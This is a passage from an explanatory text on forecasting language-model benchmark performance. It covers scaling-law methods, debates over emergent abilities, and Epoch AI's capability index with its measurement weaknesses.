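OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding performance used a similar curve. For example, if a model scores 47.5% on a four-option test, its corrected score Q is 0.30 and −ln Q is 1.20. If α is 0.2, ten times the compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.63, giving 0.76, which corresponds to a score of 60%. A hundred times the compute raises the score to 71%. The curve has the S shape needed to fit test scores, but only two numbers to fit for each test. This simplicity requires all the models to have the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

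Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. They then predicted the scores of larger runs, with up to 6.7 times that compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was about 2 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the same data, the direct law had an average relative error of 1.96%, compared with 6.35% for a two-stage forecast with a logistic curve. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger error to compounding, in which the steep second curve magnifies the errors of the first.

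They also tried a more flexible direct formula whose slope can change once. It fitted the training runs more closely than the simple law but predicted the larger runs less accurately, with a relative error of 2.71%.

These figures do not show that direct forecasts are always more accurate. The model ladder extrapolated 80 to 200 times beyond its largest run, far more than 6.7 times. Bhagia and colleagues also tried combining their two stages into a single formula with seven free parameters, but it was less accurate than their two-stage method on half of the tests. On CommonsenseQA, the fitted formula's predictions did not depend on model size. The Apple team's advantage seems to come from fitting few parameters to many training runs, which a forecaster with only a dozen runs could not do.

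### Forecasts from published models

People who can't train a ladder can use models that others have released. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, collected scores for 36 model sizes from 11 designs, spanning a factor of 100,000 in compute. Owen estimated each model's loss from its published size and training data, and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against loss. He then tested the method by leaving the most capable models out of the fit and predicting their scores.

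For overall scores on MMLU and on a hard subset of BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, the average error was 6 points when extrapolating to ten times as much compute. The error grew with larger extrapolations, and the method worked only with models that had already made some progress on the test. Owen estimated that passing 80% on BIG-Bench would take around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To be about 90% confident of passing it, he allowed for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly eight times as much.

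Single tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but a minority had far larger ones, especially multiple-choice tasks. One reason overall scores are more predictable is that unrelated errors partly cancel. If 25 tasks each have a typical error of 10 points, and the errors are independent, the typical error of their average is only 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 25). Averaging also smooths out sudden jumps. If one of the 25 tasks rises by 50 points, the average rises by 2, and if other tasks jump at other scales, the average climbs fairly steadily. But averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the tasks share, such as those from a wrong estimate of the model's loss. Even an accurate forecast of the average gives little information about any one skill.

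Owen's approach puts all models on a single scale of compute, although some developers get far more out of the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), avoid this problem by using scores on standard benchmarks to predict scores on harder ones. They found that three underlying measures explained about 97% of the variation in the scores of 77 open models, from 21 families, on eight benchmarks. The first measure, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% on its own.

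A weighted sum of these measures, passed through a logistic curve, predicts the score on a new task. The formula assumes that the same weights apply to every model family, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into these measures. Within each family, general ability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slope varied widely between families. Ten times the compute raised general ability by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family and by 0.13 in its older OPT family.

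The method requires no training, and 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough to reproduce many of the results. Ruan and colleagues used it on models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent on multi-step tasks, and they describe the prediction as precise. But GPT-4's scores on the standard benchmarks were already available. For a model that hasn't been built, a forecaster would first have to predict those scores, using the slope of its model family.

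### Using more than the average loss

Two proposals from 2026 are based on the idea that averaging the loss discards useful information, since two models with the same average loss may be good at different things. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fitted formula with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 public training runs. The network uses the scores from the first fifth of a new run, and the probabilities the model assigned to 256,000 individual tokens, to predict the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves.

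The researchers had given the logistic curves the true average loss at every point, so none of that 3.6-point error came from forecasting the loss. On model families that were not in the training data, the logistic curves' error was around four times as large as on familiar ones. On eight of ten standard benchmarks, a version of the network that used only past scores beat one that also used the average loss. The full network doesn't use that average, but it needs data from the start of the run it is forecasting, so it can't help a developer decide whether to begin the run.

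Reasoning problems pose a different difficulty, because weak models may fail all of them, leaving no differences in score to extrapolate. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give the model a complete expert solution and measure how well it predicts each step. For example, they check how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses, and give more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the right steps.

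Combinations of these measures ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. When the researchers used early checkpoints to forecast scores at 18 times the compute, the measures gave roughly half the error of existing methods. The ranking test used three strong AI models as its "experts", so it didn't measure how well human solutions would work. Patel and colleagues also needed real scores on other benchmarks to learn which measures to combine.

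The table compares the methods whose average error is given in points. The tests differ in length and difficulty, so a lower error doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

| Method | Data needed | How far the test reached | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage ladder (Bhagia and colleagues) | 16 small models with the same recipe | about 80 to 200 times the largest small run | about 4 points, 8 tests |
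| Direct power law (Krajewski and colleagues) | dozens of runs with one ratio of tokens to parameters | up to 6.7 times | about 2 points, 12 tests |
| S-curve over published models (Epoch AI) | sizes, training data and scores of public models | 10 times | 6 points, overall scores |
| Neural network (Hu and colleagues) | public training records and the first fifth of the run | rest of the same run | 2 points, 66 tasks |

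### How often scores follow a regular curve

These averages depend on which tests the researchers chose. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) sorts the 46 tasks from an earlier study by the shape of their curves. The earlier study had reported a close relation between loss and test performance, but only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, moved erratically or showed no trend.

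Lourie and colleagues also found that the curves depend on choices that seem minor, such as which text is used to measure a model's loss. When they compared models trained on two web collections, switching the held-out text from web pages to computer code reversed which collection appeared better for CoQA, a reading test. Two research teams also got different curves for the same tests. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one team's results but followed a clean curve in the other's, perhaps because the first team had used fewer answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second team's results because that team's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

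Krajewski and colleagues wrote partly in response to such claims. They argue that scores are predictable if the forecaster holds the training data constant and considers only models above a minimum scale, which varies by benchmark. When they retrained their models on web text alone, scores on eight of the twelve benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance and again fitted the power law well, but the code and mathematics scores stayed at chance. A researcher with only those models would have concluded that the code and mathematics benchmarks had no trend, even though their scores were predictable with better-chosen training data.

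The two sets of results are compatible. The 39% figure covers a broad set of tasks and a given set of models, and Lourie and colleagues say that it applies to current practice and that better techniques might raise it. The Apple study used twelve popular benchmarks and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, so it shows that regular curves exist but not how common they are. The condition about scale is also easier to check afterwards than in advance. If every model so far is guessing on a new test, nobody can tell from the scores whether the test will produce a regular curve.

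The condition about training data has independent support. Lourie and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have similar abilities, even if their size, design and number of training tokens differ. Developers can meet this condition by holding the data fixed between a ladder and its target, but outsiders who compare different companies' models can't.

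### Choosing a method when data are few

If a forecaster can train a handful of small models, the two-stage method adds a point to the second curve for every checkpoint and allows the models to differ in their ratio of tokens to parameters. The direct power law needs more finished runs, all with the same ratio, but it has only two parameters per test, which leaves less room for a bad fit. A forecaster with no training budget can use Owen's curve, which needs only published sizes, data and scores, or the method of Ruan and colleagues, which also works for models whose developers keep their compute secret. If all available models score near chance, accuracy is of little use, and the measures based on expert solutions are the most promising.

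The choice of loss also affects the accuracy of the two-stage method. For the smaller OLMo model, Bhagia and colleagues got a lower average error with loss on general web text than with task loss (2.2 points versus 3.6), but a higher error on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions. They recommend task loss as the safer choice for new kinds of test.

Noise between neighbouring checkpoints is the best early sign of a bad forecast. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss of the largest of their small models varied over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tests, this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the second stage's error for the smaller OLMo model. Small tests add more noise. On OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from chance alone, compared with 0.4 on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions.

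Forecasters should also check whether the fitted numbers make sense. For CommonsenseQA, the ladder's first stage gave an irreducible loss of zero, which would mean that a large enough model could predict every answer word for word. The second stage gave a very weak model a score of 14%, although guessing among the usual five options would score 20%. The loss forecasts for this test were indeed the worst of the eight tests, with errors of 12% and 19%. The score forecasts were off by only 3 to 4 points because the second curve is shallow there. On the steep part of HellaSwag's curve, a 12% error in loss would have moved the score by about 20 points.

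As with loss curves, a useful check is to refit with a different minimum or maximum amount of compute and see whether the forecast changes. When Krajewski and colleagues did this, the direct laws stayed fairly stable on most tests, while the two-stage forecasts were less robust. Once the large run has started, its early checkpoints can also be compared with the small models' curve. Scores that depart from the curve suggest that the final score will too.

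## Judging whether an ability will appear suddenly

The methods described so far work best once scores have started to rise. On some tests, though, every small model does no better than guessing, and then a much larger one does well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

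"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes the example of a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several factors of ten in training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at 10²³ FLOP. Another example is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance, even with their largest models, which were trained with around 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The GPT-3 team suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without changing either.

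This troubled forecasters because the flat line had misled even the people who built the model. Wei and colleagues also listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still scored no better than chance, and nobody could predict which would improve next. An ability also doesn't always appear at the same scale. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models were near chance, and it did so with less compute, perhaps because of better training data.

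### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors on different steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

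| Accuracy per step | Steps right on average | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

On a ten-step task where every step must be right, increasing accuracy per step from 80% to 95% adds only one and a half correct steps on average, but it raises the success rate from 11% to 60%. A model that gets half the steps right would probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks.

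Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, using GPT-3 models on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When only exact answers counted, scores on the longer answers jumped as models grew. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models gave exact answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of 39 metrics: exact match and right-or-wrong scoring of multiple-choice questions.

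Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. One family of small models steadily improved at classifying handwritten characters, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. Some reported jumps may also be due to chance, since BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 possible curves, and a few will look abrupt. The researchers say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and claim only that some of the reported ones are artefacts.

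### Tasks that stay flat under smoother scoring

If the metric argument is right, a flat curve should start to slope once researchers score answers more finely. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found cases where it stayed flat. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted scores against loss. Models with the same loss scored about the same. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

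For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, Du and colleagues also plotted the probability of the right answer, which stayed flat and began to rise at the same point. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier, even though the models had not become better at identifying the right answer. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. A model can halve its Brier score just by becoming less confident. Schaeffer and colleagues cited smooth Brier scores as evidence that LaMDA's jumps were artefacts, so that evidence needs to be checked for the same effect.

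*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found that the probability of the right answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA stayed flat and then rose, so smoother scoring doesn't remove every jump. The underlying knowledge may still develop gradually. Bhagia and colleagues' small models already showed a trend on MMLU when they didn't have to answer by letter, so part of the jump may come from learning that format. GSM8K isn't multiple choice, but its problems take several steps, and Du and colleagues didn't test it with a smooth measure.

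Once researchers know the loss at which an ability appears, they can estimate how much more compute a model needs to reach it. On Kaplan and colleagues' slope, a model with a loss of 2.3 would need about 2.4 times the compute to reach 2.2, and a model at 2.5 would need about 13 times. These figures would be higher if the loss were approaching a floor. However, researchers learn the threshold only after some model has crossed it, and the value of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text, tokenized the same way.

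### Sudden changes within a training run

Sometimes the loss itself drops abruptly. An *induction head* is a transformer component that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely. If a text has already mentioned Harry Potter, the head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". Induction heads help a model pick up new patterns from its prompt without further training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that they form within a short window of training that did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. In the experiments of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as the heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

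An all-or-nothing metric can't explain a sudden drop in loss, because loss reflects even small improvements. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of metrics, but still reports abrupt changes in continuous internal measures of small models.

These results concern one model over time, while Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. If every model in a family forms induction heads well before training ends, the finished models' scores need not show a jump. The timing of a sudden change can also be predictable. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a minimal setting, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length.

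Many sudden changes may also average out to a smooth loss curve. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from Michaud and colleagues that language modelling consists of many separate subtasks. Scores on a test that requires several subtasks would then stay flat until a model had learned them all. In 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

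The dispute matters less to users, who usually care about the all-or-nothing result. A program that needs ten correct steps doesn't work if only eight are correct. Snell and colleagues make the same point about policy, where the concern may be whether a model can write working malicious software at all. An underlying measure that improves smoothly may give forecasters some warning of such a jump, but it doesn't make the jump less abrupt.

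### Methods for early warning

**Partial credit.** A forecaster can extrapolate the accuracy of single steps and convert it into a success rate for whole tasks. Suppose that three successive models get 50%, 67% and 80% of steps right, so the odds of getting a step right double from one model to the next. A logistic curve then predicts 89% and 94% for the next two models. If a task takes ten steps and all must be right, the first three models complete 0.1%, 1.7% and 11% of tasks, and the forecast for the next two is 31% and 55%.

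This conversion assumes that errors are independent, and they rarely are. If a model gets every step right on 80% of problems and every step wrong on the rest, its accuracy per step and its success rate are both 80%, but the conversion would give a success rate of 11%. Forecasters should therefore check the conversion on models that already succeed sometimes. Schaeffer and colleagues used partial credit to explain existing results, and didn't forecast an unseen model. Patel and colleagues came closer to testing whether a measure can give early warning, because they used measures based on expert solutions to forecast later scores from early checkpoints.

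*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the all-or-nothing score but measures it much more finely. A model attempts each question until it succeeds once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on attempt 2,000, the estimated success rate is 0.05%, which an ordinary test would almost always record as zero.

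They then fitted a curve like the one OpenAI used for GPT-4's pass rates, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power of model size. If this quantity halves with each larger model, starting from a success rate of 0.001%, the next rates are 0.3%, 5.6%, 24% and 49%. With one attempt at each of 100 questions, the five models would get roughly 0, 0, 6, 24 and 49 right, so the ability would seem to appear at the third model.

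Hu and colleagues fitted curves to the scores of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. Their best forecast, on HumanEval, was 5.987%, and the model scored 5.990%. The other three forecasts missed by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the true score. The largest miss was on Emoji Movie, a film-guessing task that researchers had cited as an example of emergence. The predicted model had only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest one in the fit, so these results don't show that the method can predict abilities far in advance. The method also requires a task on which guessing scores zero, because lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test would hide the small gains it measures.

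Even with this much detail, some curves were hard to extend. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model must learn an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five, performance improved faster than the fitted law predicted as models grew, so extending the law from the small models would have given forecasts that were too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts.

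Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of steps that each follow the law can't cause this speed-up, because the hardest step eventually limits the whole chain. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data better, but they did not confirm that the models contain such mechanisms.

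**Fine-tuning.** Snell and colleagues brought the jump forward by training small models further on examples of the task. The more examples they used, the weaker the models that rose above chance. They described the scores with a bent line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which scores start to rise, and A sets how fast they rise. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

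E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are fitted numbers. Setting D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

To test this, they fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the forecasts with results from models of 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts of E were within 0.1 of the true value. They then left out the stronger checkpoints to see how early the method worked. The method predicted the jump at 4.3 times less compute than the jump required on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA (a test of grammar) and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast that used stronger checkpoints narrowly failed.

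These margins are small compared with the error the test allowed. At a loss of 1.8, an error of 0.1 corresponds to about a threefold difference in compute on Kaplan and colleagues' slope, although many of the errors were much smaller.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters scored at most 0.16%. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger model to test this on. They also warned that fine-tuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

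**Piecewise fits.** Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws with smooth bends. With one bend, the formula is:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y can be an error rate and x the compute. The constant a is the limiting value of y, b sets the height of the curve, c₀ is its slope before the bend, and c₁ is the change in slope at the bend. The bend is at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. This formula extrapolated better than all four simpler ones on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks.

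These tests generally used data from around a bend to predict what came after it. Before a sharp bend, the data contain almost no sign of it. Suppose a model has a tenth of the compute at which the bend occurs, with c₀ = 0 and c₁ = 1. If f is 1, the part of the error that scale can remove has already fallen by 9%, which a good test could detect, but if f is 0.2, it has fallen by only 0.0002%. Extra constants can also hurt a forecast when no bend is needed, as they did in Krajewski and colleagues' tests.

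### Interpreting a flat curve

A flat curve may mean that a test is too coarse to detect progress, or that models really lack the ability. A forecaster can check which is more likely as follows:

1. Work out what the test could have detected. If a model fails all 100 questions, its true success rate could still be about 3%. On 100 questions with four options, guessing has a standard error of about 4 points, so a score of 29% is weak evidence of skill.
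2. Change the answer format and the prompt. Failure may come from the format, and some techniques only help larger models. In Wei and colleagues' examples, asking for intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ FLOP.
3. Plot partial credit or the probability of the right answer for several model sizes, and compare it with the value that guessing would give.
4. If guessing scores zero and a computer can check the answers, sample thousands of attempts per question. Otherwise, fine-tune the strongest available models on increasing numbers of examples.
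5. If one of these measures improves with scale, treat the flat score as uninformative and extrapolate that measure instead. If all of them stay flat, current models probably lack the ability.

Even the last result supports only a short forecast. Snell and colleagues predicted abilities about two to four times the compute ahead, which is six to twelve months if compute grows fourfold a year. PaLM succeeded on Word in Context with about eight times GPT-3's compute, which is beyond that range.

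## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

Even a benchmark whose scores follow a regular curve can't track progress for long. It separates models only while their scores lie between chance and *saturation*, the point at which the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses two examples to explain why a long record of progress needs more than one benchmark. GPT-2 was much more capable than its predecessor GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's much later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The paper, by a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, presents a method that places models on a single scale even if they never took the same tests.

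### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

The method is close to *item response theory*, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is a logistic function of the gap between capability and difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores change around that point. Solving for the gap gives:

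C_m − D_b = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α_b

Suppose that an older model took only an easy benchmark and scored 60%, while a newer model took only a hard one and scored 70%. A third model took both and scored 90% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the comparison runs as follows:

1. The third model is 22 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 14 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is about 36 points more difficult.
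2. The older model is 4 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty.
3. The newer model is 8 points above the hard benchmark's difficulty.
4. The newer model is therefore about 40 points more capable than the older one (36 + 8 − 4).

The newer model would score about 99% on the easy benchmark, and the older model would score about 4% on the hard one, so neither benchmark alone could have measured the gap between the models well.

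The result depends heavily on the third model. If it had scored 95% on the easy benchmark instead of 90%, the estimated gap would be 48 points. The example also assumes the slopes are known. If the hard benchmark's slope were 0.2, the gap would be only 29 points. In practice the slopes have to be estimated from the same data, so a benchmark can't be placed reliably unless several of the models tested on it were also tested on the other benchmarks.

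Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then found the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so it doesn't assume any trend over time, but the best models' estimated capabilities rose roughly in a straight line.

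Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

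Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. On the original scale, these two models are 0.84 apart and GPT-4 is 0.21 below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so GPT-4 scores 5 points lower on the ECI, at 125.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate. The published score is the average of that range, with a 90% interval around it. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of capability. With a slope of 0.1, for example, an error of two percentage points in a score of 50% moves the estimated capability by 0.8 points,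 while the same error in a score of 95% can move it by 5 points.

The table shows some of the record-setting models in Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
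| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

No model released by the start of August 2026 scored higher than Claude Fable 5. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, which is one basis for claims that progress has sped up. Earlier gains are less certain than later ones. GPT-4's interval allows for a gain of 0 to 9 points between its release and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15 months later.

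The index also shows how long a single benchmark can stay useful. WeirdML, a machine-learning coding test, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but scores rise more steeply with the index on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) than on WeirdML (0.08). A model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, the leading models would cross that range in two and a half years on WeirdML and in less than one on ARC-AGI.

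### How far scores move when the index changes

Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's score can change even if nobody tests that model again. Between an earlier edition of its table and the current one, o3-pro fell by 1.2 points and Grok 4 by 0.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 0.5. These changes are small, since 1.2 points is about a month of progress at the recent pace, but they can matter when comparing similar models. For example, o3-pro's lead over o3 shrank from 2 points to less than half a point.

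Scores at the top have moved more. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a news site, reported index scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and both have since risen by more than a point. These models score well above GPT-5, the upper of the two fixed points, so any change in the estimated distance between the fixed points changes their lead over it. If new data made the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 10% smaller, the index would still show that gap as 20 points, but Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5 would grow from 12.5 points to 13.9. The estimated pace of progress would also rise, from 14 points a year to nearly 16.

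Forecasters should therefore take all their scores from one edition. Comparing GPT-5.5 Pro's June score with Claude Fable 5's current score would give a gap of 2.5 points, three times the gap in the current edition.

### Weak links between tests

An error in the link between two benchmarks affects every comparison that relies on it. Such errors are hardest to avoid for new, difficult tests, because most models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests. Until more models do well on them, the few that do may look more capable than they are.

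Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured how weak some of these links are. He planned to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis, so he audited the data instead. His audit covers 62 AI systems and evidence up to 12 August 2026.

Costa tested linking on seven systems that METR had measured on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time-horizon tasks, fitting a line to the logarithms of the two sets of results. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every time horizon by the same factor, which would leave the growth rate unchanged. The slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). At that slope, two models whose time horizons differ by a factor of 8 on the old version would differ by a factor of about 12 on the new one, with a range of 8.4 to 18 across the interval. A forecaster who joined the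 two series without adjusting for this could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

Six systems had scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and more answer options. In raw percentages, the slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.31, so the new test seemed to spread models further apart. After a logistic conversion like the one in the capability index, the slope was 0.98, which is consistent with the tests differing only in difficulty. This is mildly encouraging for the index, but with only six systems the interval is wide, from 0.79 to 1.16.

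With so few shared systems, both comparisons could reliably detect a slope difference only if it was at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared systems for the time horizons and 23 for MMLU, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Costa notes that his method treats the old scores as exact and that MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in more than difficulty. The two links he studied are also outside the ECI, which has many overlapping benchmarks and can give each version of a test its own difficulty and slope. However, the ECI also needs enough shared models to estimate those difficulties and slopes.

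Scores from different indices can be hard to compare when few results connect their benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI draws mostly on the company's own benchmarks, and few results connect these to the public data, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his audit (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, this is equivalent to having fewer than two equally large sources. Results that share tasks and methods can share errors, so 52 measurements from one programme are much weaker evidence than 52 independent ones. The 73% figure applies to the data Costa selected, which he does not present as a complete record of the field.

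The audit also found that only seven of the 62 systems had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, which limits attempts to relate capability to compute. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had compute estimates but no time horizon, while 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate. The ECI helps with the lack of time horizons because it scores open and closed models on one scale, but it doesn't provide the missing compute estimates.

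### What goes into the average

The ECI depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) warns that these are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. The paper also builds an index from WeirdML alone, on which progress followed a single straight line, without the faster pace that the ECI shows for reasoning models. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers may have trained for less. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

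An area's weight in the index also depends on how many benchmarks cover it. If someone split a benchmark into two of similar difficulty, Ho and colleagues' method would count it roughly twice, even though the questions were the same. Fitting the statistical model to individual questions would avoid this, and Epoch AI did so for a separate mathematics index, but only average scores are available for many benchmarks.

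A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models tend to do better than their capability scores predict on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests skill with images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. The ranking of two such models can depend on which tests they took, and a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite excelling at its speciality. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show some of these differences.

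Scores also depend on the *harness*, which is the software, tools and instructions used to run a model on a test. Epoch AI uses a consistent setup for the benchmarks it runs itself, but the results it collects from other sources often come from different setups. When a model had several results on the same benchmark, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which favours models that people have tested more often.

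Developers may also choose which results to publish, or train their models to do well on particular tests. Epoch AI tries to limit the effect of selective reporting by including its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad. This doesn't solve the problem of training for the test. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for tests more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models lag behind closed ones.

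### How much averaging helps

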